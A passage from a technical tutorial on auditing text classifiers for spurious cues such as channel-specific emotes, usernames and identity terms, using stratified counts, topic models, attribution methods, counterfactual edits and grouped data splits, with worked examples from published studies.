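None of these scores can distinguish the greeting from an insult, because the greeting is associated with toxicity in the pooled data. A stratified check repeats the count within each channel. The greeting's $z$ falls from 17.4 to zero in both, because within each channel, messages with the greeting are toxic as often as messages without it. By contrast, if "idiot" occurs in 350 of A's messages, 320 of them toxic, and in 50 of B's, 40 of them toxic, its $z$ is 19.6 in A and 24.3 in B.

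With two channels, an analyst can rank words by the lower of the two scores. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does this with log-odds scores from two benchmarks for AI agents, so a word has to stand out in both. With hundreds of small channels, the lowest score would mostly reflect noise. A standard alternative, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, combines the evidence from all of them:

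$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / N_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / N_k}$$

In channel $k$, $a_k$ toxic and $b_k$ harmless messages contain the word, $c_k$ toxic and $d_k$ harmless messages don't, and $N_k$ is the total number of messages. The greeting's odds ratio is 2.4 in the pooled data, but exactly 1 by this formula.

When a few accounts write many of the messages, as in the Waseem and Hovy corpus, word counts can make one person's habit look widespread. Counting how many authors use a word, instead of how many messages contain it, prevents this, and Lucy and Bamman did so for subreddit vocabulary.

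The method works for any suspected confounder. Monroe and colleagues compared female and male senators within the Democratic Party, because more of the women were Democrats and comparing the whole Senate would have mixed gender with party. The women still used the word "woman" more, and the men used "mother" more.

A result from one platform or labelling method may not hold for another. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, compared posts that people had labelled for stress with posts labelled automatically, for example because the user had reported a diagnosis. Adding short character sequences to a classifier based on writing style lowered F1 by 0.072 on average with human labels but raised it by 0.020 with automatic ones. Both groups mixed Reddit and Twitter posts, so Hassan also compared them within each platform. On Twitter, F1 again fell with human labels, by 0.084, and rose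 with automatic ones, by 0.063. On Reddit, it fell with both, by 0.060 and 0.023 respectively. Stress keywords had also been removed from the human-labelled tweets, which could by itself make character sequences less useful.

Stratifying by channel also fails to catch features that leak the label, such as the subscriber emotes. Stratifying by the wrong variable, such as moderator attention, can create false correlations. Small channels may have too few messages to reveal any pattern.

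### When the channel supplies the label

Many mental-health datasets take their labels from the subreddit, so a post in r/Anxiety counts as an anxiety post. Every post in a subreddit then has the same label, which makes it impossible to compare differently labelled posts from the same community. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) also rules out comparing differently labelled posts by the same author, because it drops the posts of users who wrote in both the mental-health and the control subreddits. Its control posts are about subjects such as hobbies, politics and sport, while common expressions in the mental-health posts include "panic attack" and "my psychiatrist", so a classifier could score well by recognising the subject.

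In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) used simple counts to audit a dataset of this kind, with 46,074 posts from four subreddits. They found that 69.3% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a variant. Posts in the other classes named their own condition less often, from 39.8% for depression to 47.9% for bipolar disorder. Measuring the association between the word and the anxiety class would also require the share of posts in the other subreddits that mention anxiety.

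Huynh and Pham then deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts. F1 for anxiety fell by 8.6 points for GPT-5.6-luna, which they had not trained on the data, and by 25.4 points for a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model. Some of the loss may come from the gaps left in the sentences. The word "anxiety" is a reasonable cue for a post about anxiety, but relying on it is a problem if the classifier is supposed to find people who haven't yet named their condition, as Huynh and Pham intend.

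### Do the classes differ in subject?

Single-word counts can miss a difference that is spread over hundreds of words, each with a small leaning. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. The most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_k P(w \mid \text{topic } k)\,P(\text{topic } k \mid \text{text})$$

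The analyst fits the topic model without the labels, then compares how common each topic is in each class. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, did this with about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They chose 20 topics because that number gave the most coherent word groups. They assigned each comment to its most probable topic, sorted the topics by hand into three categories, and then applied the same model to Founta and colleagues' tweets.

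| Texts | General or mixed topics | Profanity, identity groups and personal attacks | Wikipedia business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, toxic | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Wikipedia, harmless | 24% | 18% | 58% |
| Twitter, harmless | 51% | 28% | 21% |

Most harmless Wikipedia comments were about editing, sources or copyright. In one topic with words such as "page" and "edit", 0.4% of 10,471 comments were toxic. A classifier can therefore learn to treat talk about editing as a sign that a comment is harmless, which is of little use on Twitter. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the comments on Wikipedia business, which made up 54% of the data, the classifier performed as well as before on Wikipedia and was better at recognising both abusive and harmless tweets.

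Sometimes a difference in subject is legitimate. Another Wikipedia topic consisted mainly of swear words, and 97% of its comments were toxic. Someone has to read the words and decide whether the subject is part of what the label means. The way data is selected can also skew the subjects within a class. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* used BERTopic, a tool that finds topics using language-model vectors, and found that racism dominated its test data. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes two measures that compare a dataset's topics with the keywords people often use to search for hate speech.

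Davidson and Bhattacharya fitted 30 topics to 75,023 tweets, using a model in which a topic's frequency could depend on the abuse label and on the estimated probability that the tweet was in African-American English. Only two topics were strongly linked to abuse, and both contained curse words. One was also strongly associated with the dialect. For a tweet with an 80% probability of being in African-American English, more than half of the content was predicted to come from that topic. Many of the topic's typical tweets did not seem intended as abuse. The dialect estimates may rely on some of the same words that influenced the annotators, which would exaggerate the link.

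Topic models are a poor tool for finding rare slang. Davidson and Bhattacharya removed 57,392 of 65,961 terms because each occurred in fewer than five tweets. They also warned that tweets are short for this method, and they could not agree on names for seven of the 30 topics. Twitch messages, at two or three words each, would be even harder to model. An analyst could join all the messages in a channel into one document, but would then lose each message's separate label.

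### Can the text reveal the channel?

Another check is to train a separate classifier to predict the channel instead of the label. If it does much better than guessing, the text contains enough information to identify the training context. In the two-channel data, a rule that assigned messages with the greeting to A and all others to B would be right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used the full vocabulary would do much better. Fomin's classifier, for example, nearly always identified the dataset a prompt came from.

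Recognising the channel helps a classifier predict the label only if toxicity rates differ between channels. The analyst can measure how well the channel alone predicts the label by scoring each message with its channel's toxicity rate. In the example, this gives an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half. If both channels had the same rate, the AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Nakandala and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict a streamer's gender from the words in the channel's chat, after removing obvious giveaways such as "he" and "girl". It was right 74% of the time. Its strongest cues included "boobs" and "game", but also "emily", "cassie", "adam" and "chris", which look like the names of particular streamers or regulars. These would be little help in a channel where nobody has those names.

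This check shows whether a label classifier could use differences between channels to predict labels, but the classifier may not do so. Channels can also be easy to tell apart for legitimate reasons. If one channel's members insult each other more, the insults help to identify it.

### The same words on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli combined word counts, a comparison across platforms and human judgment in their audit, then tested whether acting on the results helped. They used hate-speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab (a social network with little moderation) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). They chose datasets whose makers used similar definitions of hate speech and mostly avoided keyword searches. Each dataset had between 1,192 and 3,937 hateful texts.

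Ramponi and Tonelli computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each BERT word piece and the hateful label on each platform. The top ten were largely about religion on Gab and about race on Stormfront. On Twitter, "rt", which marks a retweet, ranked third, the username placeholder fifth and "trump" seventh. All three dropped out of the top ten when the scores were rescaled to make the platforms comparable and then averaged. "People" rose from tenth on Twitter to eighth, and "white", "black" and "jews" were among the top four. Averaging therefore lowers the rank of platform-specific cues but keeps misleading cues that the platforms share.

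Two annotators with experience in linguistics and hate-speech work judged the 200 highest-ranked tokens, with five example posts for each. They decided whether a token was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority group, which gave four types:

| | About a minority group | Not about a minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs, including reclaimed ones | "kill", "idiots", swear words |
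| Spurious | "muslim", "woman", "gay" | "people", "country", "yeah" |

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.69 to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Word pieces were especially hard to judge. The final lists had 40 spurious identity tokens and 82 other spurious tokens.

Ramponi and Tonelli fine-tuned BERT on each of the four datasets and tested each resulting model on all four. For some models, they removed one type of spurious token from the training texts, and for others they masked it by replacing every such token with a single marker that never appears in the test texts. They measured robustness by F1 and fairness by the false-positive rate, which is how often the classifier labeled harmless texts containing the identity terms as hateful. The table gives averages in percent.

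| Training data | F1, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, same platform | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 64.0 | 17.4 | 23.6 |
| Identity tokens removed | 72.0 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Identity tokens masked | 72.3 | 62.0 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| Other spurious tokens removed | 72.7 | 63.9 | 18.0 | 25.6 |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 63.9 | 16.5 | 23.2 |

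Masking the identity tokens halved the false positives but lowered F1 by about two points on other platforms. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the classifier flagged fewer texts about these groups overall, including hateful ones. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking was fairer than removal because removal lets the classifier transfer the association to the surrounding words. However, the test texts must not contain the marker. Huynh and Pham deleted condition names from their test posts instead of masking them because the number of markers would have revealed which posts had named a condition most often.

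Treating the other spurious tokens had almost no effect on F1 on new platforms, although Ramponi and Tonelli had expected it to improve robustness. When they trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, removing these tokens raised the false-positive rate from 40% to 54%. One likely reason is that they selected tokens by their average score across platforms, which favours words that predict hate everywhere. "Rt", their example of a platform-specific cue, isn't on the final list, so the experiments never removed it.

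## What does inspecting a trained model show?

Word counts describe the training data, but a classifier may use only some of the patterns in that data. An analyst has to examine the trained classifier to learn which ones it uses.

### Reading the largest weights

The simplest way to inspect a logistic regression model is to sort the tokens by feature weight and read both ends of the list. Wang and Culotta (2020) did this in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* for a classifier of sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure". Two annotators then labeled some of the most heavily weighted words from this and three other datasets as genuine or spurious. In a set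 of toxic tweets, they judged 72 of 117 words spurious.

A list of large weights is therefore a good place to look for possible spurious cues, but the size of a weight can mislead because it measures the effect of one occurrence and doesn't account for how often the token occurs. In the earlier comparison of L2 penalties, at a penalty strength of 1, a token that appeared in five messages, all toxic, got a weight of 1.18, while the greeting, which affects 2,100 messages, got 0.87. Multiplying each weight by the number of messages reverses their order, giving about 6 for the rare token and about 1,800 for the greeting.

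Tokens that occur together also share weight. Suppose every message with the greeting also contains a waving emote. Only the sum of the two weights affects the score, and an L2 penalty splits it evenly because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. Each token gets about 0.43. If ten tokens always appeared together, each would get less than 0.09 and none would stand out, although together they would affect predictions as much as the greeting did alone.

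A token can even have a large weight without any link to the label. Suppose a streamer's mascot is a raccoon known as "the trash panda", and the only insult in the chat is to call someone "trash". Viewers mention the mascot equally often in toxic and harmless messages. If a message contains $s$ insults and $d$ mentions of the mascot, "trash" occurs $s+d$ times and "panda" occurs $d$ times, so

$$s = x_{\text{trash}} - x_{\text{panda}}$$

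The best weighted sum gives "trash" a weight of 1 and "panda" a weight of −1. The negative weight only cancels the uses of "trash" that aren't insults, but an analyst might wrongly conclude that "panda" is a sign of friendly conversation. Statisticians call a variable like "panda" a suppressor.

The example adapts one from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, in which one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. They also constructed a case in which the uninformative feature gets the larger weight. The averages of the two classes differ by 3 on the first feature and by 0 on the second, and the features are correlated within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, multiplies the difference in averages by the inverse of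 the covariance matrix:

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second feature gets twice the weight of the first, although its correlation with the label is only 0.04 and the first's is 0.83. The large weight is useful because the combined score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

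Haufe and colleagues recommend reading, instead of the weights, the covariance between each feature and the classifier's score. In both examples, this covariance is zero for the suppressor. They show that the weights are proportional to this covariance only when the features are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of words.

The covariance would show no link between "panda" and toxicity, but it would still link the greeting to toxicity, because the two do occur together in the pooled data. Haufe and colleagues note that for classifiers fitted by ordinary least squares, each word's covariance with the label gives the same pattern. The remedy then amounts to comparing each word with the label separately, much as PMI does, and it likewise fails to account for confounders. A suppressor is also worth keeping, because without "panda" the classifier would flag harmless messages about the mascot.

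### Explaining one prediction at a time

A neural network has no single weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each token contributed to one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best known, LIME. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted and asks the classifier for a probability on each copy. It then fits a small linear model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ on those copies, by minimising

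$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is a copy, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The user limits the number of words in $g$, and the weights of those words are the explanation.

The taunt "gg uninstall pls zorkHype" has only 16 versions with words deleted, including the full text and the empty one. If all 16 count equally, the classifier from the first section gives these attributions:

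| Token | Average change in the probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| zorkHype | +0.33 |
| uninstall | +0.26 |
| gg | −0.14 |
| pls | +0.02 |

LIME adds little here because the weights were already known. But LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so the same procedure works for a neural network.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain predictions from a support vector machine that distinguished posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts about Christianity. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but the explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the classifier used the names of prolific posters instead.

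Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject. It was 57.3% accurate, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of the suspicious words scored lower on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). As in the planted-token experiments described earlier, the classifier with the higher in-distribution score generalised less well.

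People without training in machine learning could make similar repairs. Crowd workers read ten explanations per round and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and substantially improved accuracy on the web pages. Accuracy improved more when an algorithm chose posts whose explanations covered many important words than when posts were chosen at random.

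Most people know that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but far fewer could say whether an emote is related to toxicity. Wang and Culotta's annotators agreed on 96% of words, and they disagreed mainly because they differed in their knowledge of slang and abbreviations.

An analyst can also compare each word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, as Chew and colleagues did, but this helps little with an emote that was not in the model's earlier training data.

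### What an attribution leaves open

In the newsgroup example, LIME correctly identified "Posting" as a word the classifier used. The readers concluded for themselves that the word was a bad reason to call a post atheist. In the taunt, "zorkHype" and "uninstall" both get positive attributions, and the numbers don't show which one is the insult. An attribution also can't show whether a token became predictive through a confounder, biased selection or label leakage, because it describes the classifier rather than how the data arose.

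Suppressors further complicate inspection. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a minimum requirement, that any feature to which a method gives significant importance should have a statistical association with the label. It reports that LIME and several other popular methods do not meet this requirement. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also notes that the problem affects common explanation methods as well as linear weights.

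Deleting a feature to see whether accuracy falls has the same problem. Removing "panda" would lower accuracy, which would make the word look like evidence about toxicity even though it isn't. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much performance drops, can also assign importance to a suppressor.

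These objections apply mainly to conclusions about the label. LIME correctly shows that the classifier's output changes when "panda" is deleted. But the deletion also changes the remark, from "the trash panda is back" to "the trash is back". If the analyst instead replaces the whole phrase with "the raccoon", both tokens disappear, their weights cancel and the score stays the same. The classifier is therefore sensitive to the word "panda" but not to the mascot. The conclusions an analyst can draw from an edit depend on whether a writer might make the same change.

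### Automating the search for suspects

Reading explanations one at a time is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for spurious words. Wang and Culotta began with the words that had the largest weights and looked for natural comparisons in the data. For each sentence containing a word, they took up to five words on either side and used BERT to find the most similar context without that word. For example, "refreshing" in a positive sentence matched "rare" in a negative one, while "spielberg" matched "kevin" in another positive sentence. With labels of 1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word $w$ that occurs in $N$ sentences is

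$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w}\bigl(y_s - y_{s^*}\bigr)$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the original sentence and $y_{s^*}$ the label of its match. A large effect suggests that the word itself matters. Because some matches are poor, Wang and Culotta did not rely on $\tau_w$ alone. They trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine from the effect, the closeness of the matches and related measures, using 113 to 264 hand-labelled words per dataset.

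The AUC of this word classifier ranged from 0.66 on Kindle reviews to 0.82 on toxic Wikipedia comments. When it was trained on one dataset and applied to another with the same task, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74. In the toxic tweets, the word it ranked as most likely to be spurious was "edkrassen", apparently a username. Removing the suspected words raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tweets where such a word pointed to the wrong label. On the film and Kindle reviews, however, removing them lowered performance where they had pointed to the right label, and overall performance gradually fell.

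The method depends on finding good matches, and Wang and Culotta attribute many of its errors to words that were too rare to have good matches. Twitch chat would be harder because a message may consist of only a greeting, which leaves no context to match. Pairing such messages with random ones that lack the greeting would give $\tau_w = 0.35$ in the pooled two-channel data, which reproduces the false link, while matching within each channel would give zero.

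Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, searched for spurious tokens without using hand-labelled words. They measured each token's importance by BERT's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each token when it forms its summary of the text. They then applied the same classifier to a second dataset and looked for tokens that were important only in the first. For example, "good" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.

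This comparison also picks out words such as "delicious", which is a genuine cue but rare in film reviews. The last step therefore replaces each suspect word with synonyms. If accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably a shortcut, because the classifier relied on the word itself rather than its meaning. In one kitchen product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

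Crowd workers then judged whether each suspected shortcut determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 that they confirmed as shortcuts.

| Reviews | Attention only | With the second dataset | With synonyms as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

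Each step helped or did no harm, but about two thirds of the words finally flagged in film reviews were still false alarms. Attention is also a debatable measure of a word's importance, but Wang and colleagues got similar results for films and Yelp when they replaced it with integrated gradients, a method based on how the output responds to gradual changes in the input.

Slang causes trouble at every step of Wang and colleagues' method. To keep rare tokens from scoring high by chance, they subtract $\lambda/\log(1+c)$ from the logarithm of a token's importance, where $c$ is its count. With $\lambda = 8$, a token that occurs five times needs about 30 times the importance of one that occurs 2,100 times to rank equally. An insult used in only one community looks like a shortcut because it is absent from the second dataset. The synonym step relies on general word lists, which are unlikely to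 include a streamer's emotes. Even ordinary words could get loose replacements, such as "ipod" for "iPhone".

### From correlation to dependence

Ravuru and Srivastava also object that comparing datasets works only if the spurious pattern is missing from at least one of them. If both datasets include channel A, or their annotators share a habit, the pattern will look genuine. Their own pipeline, UNMASK, needs no second dataset because it edits the pattern out of texts.

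GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, first reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as short Python code that returns true or false for any text, such as `"zorkHype" in text.split()` for the invented emote. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description.

The patterns are executable, so software can count them in thousands of texts without further judgement. UNMASK uses 70% of the sampled data to test whether each pattern is associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the remaining 30%. The number of patterns fell from 625 proposed to ten for natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate, and from 1,695 to ten for toxicity in online comments.

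The next check uses texts in which the emote suggests the wrong label. If a classifier flags harmless messages with "zorkHype" more often than harmless messages without it, the classifier may be relying on the emote. But the two groups of messages could also differ in other ways, so the last check uses counterfactual edits.

Take the invented post "lol garbage aim zorkHype", which insults another player. Suppose the classifier has a bias of −1.6 and gives "lol" a weight of −0.2, "garbage" 1.5, "aim" 0 and "zorkHype" 1.6. The edit replaces the emote with "mikaHype", a similar emote from another stream that the classifier has never seen:

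| Version | Correct label | Score | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lol garbage aim zorkHype | toxic | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| lol garbage aim mikaHype | toxic | −0.3 | 0.43 |

Changing only the emote leaves the insult intact, but the probability falls by 0.36 and the classifier no longer flags the post. The classifier therefore depended on the emote for this prediction.

UNMASK repeats this for many texts. GPT-4o writes the edit, and code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label, and UNMASK accepts the edit only if the two labels match. It counts a pattern as exploited if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

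### Which patterns the classifiers used

On natural language inference, the patterns that passed for both BERT and RoBERTa included words shared by the two sentences and negation in the second. Removing the broadest kind of word overlap lowered the associated label's probability by an average of 15 percentage points. Three patterns involving words such as "no" and "never" affected only BERT.

The pattern most strongly correlated with a label has "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as the 7.9 points for ordinary negation, which passed, but the pattern was tested on only 27 edited pairs, compared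 with 421 for negation.

On toxicity, both classifiers relied on all ten patterns. Removing one of these, mentions of race or ethnicity, lowered the probability of "toxic" by over 45 percentage points. The largest drop, about 66 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Such words are real evidence of toxicity, so a pattern isn't necessarily spurious just because UNMASK finds that a classifier depends on it. Each figure is also an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern, because an edit could remove several patterns at once.

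BERT exploited none of the 13 patterns that UNMASK tested on sentiment data. All of them consisted of ordinary sentiment words such as "worst" and "excellent", and removing them changed the predictions by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label measures. But BERT surely uses sentiment words in some way. The predictions probably changed so little because an edit that keeps a review negative has to express the criticism in other words, which BERT also associates with negative reviews. If so, BERT can still use the removed words without depending on them. The much larger drops for toxicity may mean that the classifiers fail to detect hostility once the explicit insults are gone.

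Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to correct the classifiers. For natural language inference, they trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the patterns, which made training less likely to teach BERT the same patterns. On a test where word overlap is misleading, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose four points from 74.5%.

For toxicity classification, they retrained only the final layer, using data in which each pattern was equally common with both labels. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. BERT's lowest accuracy among these categories rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work had raised the lowest accuracy to 70.1% using identity labels supplied by people.

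BERT's lowest score was only 64.8% when the ten words with the highest PMI replaced UNMASK's patterns. All ten were insults, so balancing them did little about identity terms. With the correction method used earlier for inference, however, the PMI words did better than UNMASK's patterns, 69.3% against 66.0%, so a better list of suspected cues doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

### Edits that change the meaning by accident

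The test works only if the edit doesn't change the correct label. Suppose someone reacts to a missed shot with "nice aim zorkLUL", where the emote is a laughing face. Deleting the emote turns the mockery into praise, so the probability of "toxic" should fall. That drop would show that the classifier uses the emote's meaning, not that it relies on a spurious cue. Replacing the emote with "LUL", a laughing emote available across Twitch, would keep the mockery and remove only the link to the channel.

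A language model that can't interpret the emote could miss this both when writing the edit and when checking the label. This is a real risk, since the small model Ansari and colleagues tested could describe few channel emotes. Channel members are better placed to label both versions, preferably without knowing which is the original.

Edits to ordinary English can also change the label by accident. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 preserved the label, 49 of 50 for toxicity and 45 of 50 for inference. Some of the failures had softened a claim, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". If each failure lowered the associated label's probability by 50 points, the 10% failure rate for inference would by itself produce an average drop of five points. That is more than the three-point threshold and most of the 6.7-point drop for the weakest inference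 pattern that passed. For toxicity, the same calculation gives a drop of one point, which is negligible compared with drops of 24 to 67 points.

An edit can also fail by leaving the cue in place. If the analyst replaces "zorkHype" with "zorkGG", a model that splits words into pieces may still use "zork", so its prediction could stay the same even though it depends on the streamer's name. An emote from another stream avoids this, but it may have its own learned weight if that stream was in the training data. Comparing results across several replacements helps separate the effect of removing one cue from the effect of adding another.

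## Does the classifier survive a change of author, channel or platform?

Testing a classifier on unfamiliar authors or channels can expose cues that nobody suspected, because the habits peculiar to the training context all disappear at once. Editing a text tests only one suspected cue at a time. Testing on unfamiliar authors or channels requires a grouped split, which puts all the texts from one author or channel in either the training set or the test set.

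### How a grouped split works

Take eight invented messages. A viewer called grumbo signs every message, and "spoon" is an in-joke in channel A.

| No. | Channel | Author | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | grumbo | uninstall, spoon ~grumbo | toxic |
| 2 | A | grumbo | trash aim, spoon ~grumbo | toxic |
| 3 | A | pekka | clown spoon | toxic |
| 4 | A | pekka | brb, food | harmless |
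| 5 | B | odin | you're so bad | toxic |
| 6 | B | odin | hello chat | harmless |
| 7 | B | lena | nice shot | harmless |
| 8 | B | lena | gg everyone | harmless |

Here are three ways to put half of them in the test set:

| Split | Test messages | "~grumbo" on both sides? | "spoon" on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2, 4, 5, 7 | yes | yes |
| By author | 1, 2, 7, 8 | no | yes |
| By channel | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | no |

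After the random split, a classifier can get message 2 right by recognising the signature. The author split prevents that, but the in-joke still helps because pekka uses it too. Only the channel split removes both cues. In larger datasets, a random split almost always puts a prolific author's messages in both the training and test sets. If someone wrote ten messages and each has an 80% chance of going into training, all ten end up in the same set only 11% of the time.

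The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove copies, as before counting words. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) describes a simple way to measure their effect, which is to delete every training post that is identical to a test post.
2. Attach a group to each text, such as its author or channel.
3. Shuffle the groups instead of the texts, and assign whole groups to training or test. For cross-validation, divide the list of groups into folds, as *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) did with user IDs.
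4. Check that no group is on both sides and that the labels have similar proportions. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) kept users separate while balancing its label within each part.
5. Only then build the vocabulary, tune the penalty or duplicate rare examples, using the training part alone. A validation set needs the same grouping.

To split the texts by time instead of at random, the analyst picks a date, trains on earlier texts and tests on later ones. To split by platform, the analyst trains on one site and tests on another. An author who writes in several channels can appear on both sides of a channel split, unless the analyst also drops that author's texts from training.

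The way the data is split determines what kind of generalisation is tested. Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023), in *Understanding Lexical Biases when Identifying Gang-related Social Media Communications*, looked for tweets by people affected by gang violence in Chicago. Their positive examples came from 12 accounts in the online circles of two teenagers who had been killed. Splitting by tweet tests whether a classifier recognises new tweets by people already in the training data. Leaving out one account at a time tests it on a new member of a known circle, and training on only one of the circles tests it on a new community when the other is held out. But the negative examples were always random Chicago tweets from one month of 2017. A cue that marks the random sample, such as mentions of a news story from that month, would still look predictive under all three splits.

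Splitting data by author requires author identifiers. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, assigned 70% of users to training and 15% each to validation and testing. The data were 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety subreddits and half from general ones. But the general posts lacked consistent user identifiers, so it is hard to see how the split could have separated authors in that half of the data. The training and test posts also came from the same subreddits, so the F1 of 89.3% is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in new communities.

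### What happened to the near-perfect hate-speech scores

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-ran two neural networks that had scored 93% and 94% F1 on the Waseem and Hovy corpus, and found a different error in each.

Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) learned their word vectors from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar (2018) tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. With a 15% test set, Arango and colleagues calculate that a tripled tweet has a 38% chance of appearing in both. But about 98% of the hateful tweets in the test set would have a copy in training, because the other two copies both land in the test set only about 2% of the time. A program that memorised the training tweets would therefore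 recognise nearly all the hateful test tweets.

The table gives F1 averaged over the classes. The classes are racist, sexist and other tweets in the first two rows, and hateful and other tweets in the rest.

| Training and test data | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Errors corrected, random split | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Unseen authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
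| Another dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Altered training data, unseen authors | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Altered training data, SemEval 2019 | 51.6 | 54.1 |

In the version of the corpus that Arango and colleagues downloaded, two accounts had written 65% of the hateful tweets. The researchers split the data by author and kept at least 85% of each class in training, so both accounts had to be in the training set. The two classifiers found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets in the test set, which came from less prolific authors. Because the "Vile Islam" account was in the training set, the test set contained very little racism.

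The author split also changed the class proportions. The reported precision and recall imply that about 53% of the test tweets were hateful, compared with 32% of the whole corpus. This affects F1 but doesn't directly affect recall, the share of hateful tweets that a classifier finds. The two networks found between 48% and 81% of the racist and sexist tweets on the corrected random split, and the drop to 15% and 3.5% on the author split is better evidence of a problem than the drop in F1.

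Arango and colleagues then altered the training data. They limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets by other people from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. This restored most of the score on unseen authors. But all the added tweets were hateful, so anything that identified their source also predicted the label, which may explain the recovery. On SemEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 and 62. But 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score 59.

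These networks are small by current standards. In 2025, *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* reported that performance on other datasets rose with model size. It also found that training only a linear layer on top of NV-Embed, instead of fine-tuning the model, lowered scores by less than two points on the dataset used for training but by up to seven points on others.

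### New topics and a new network on Telegram

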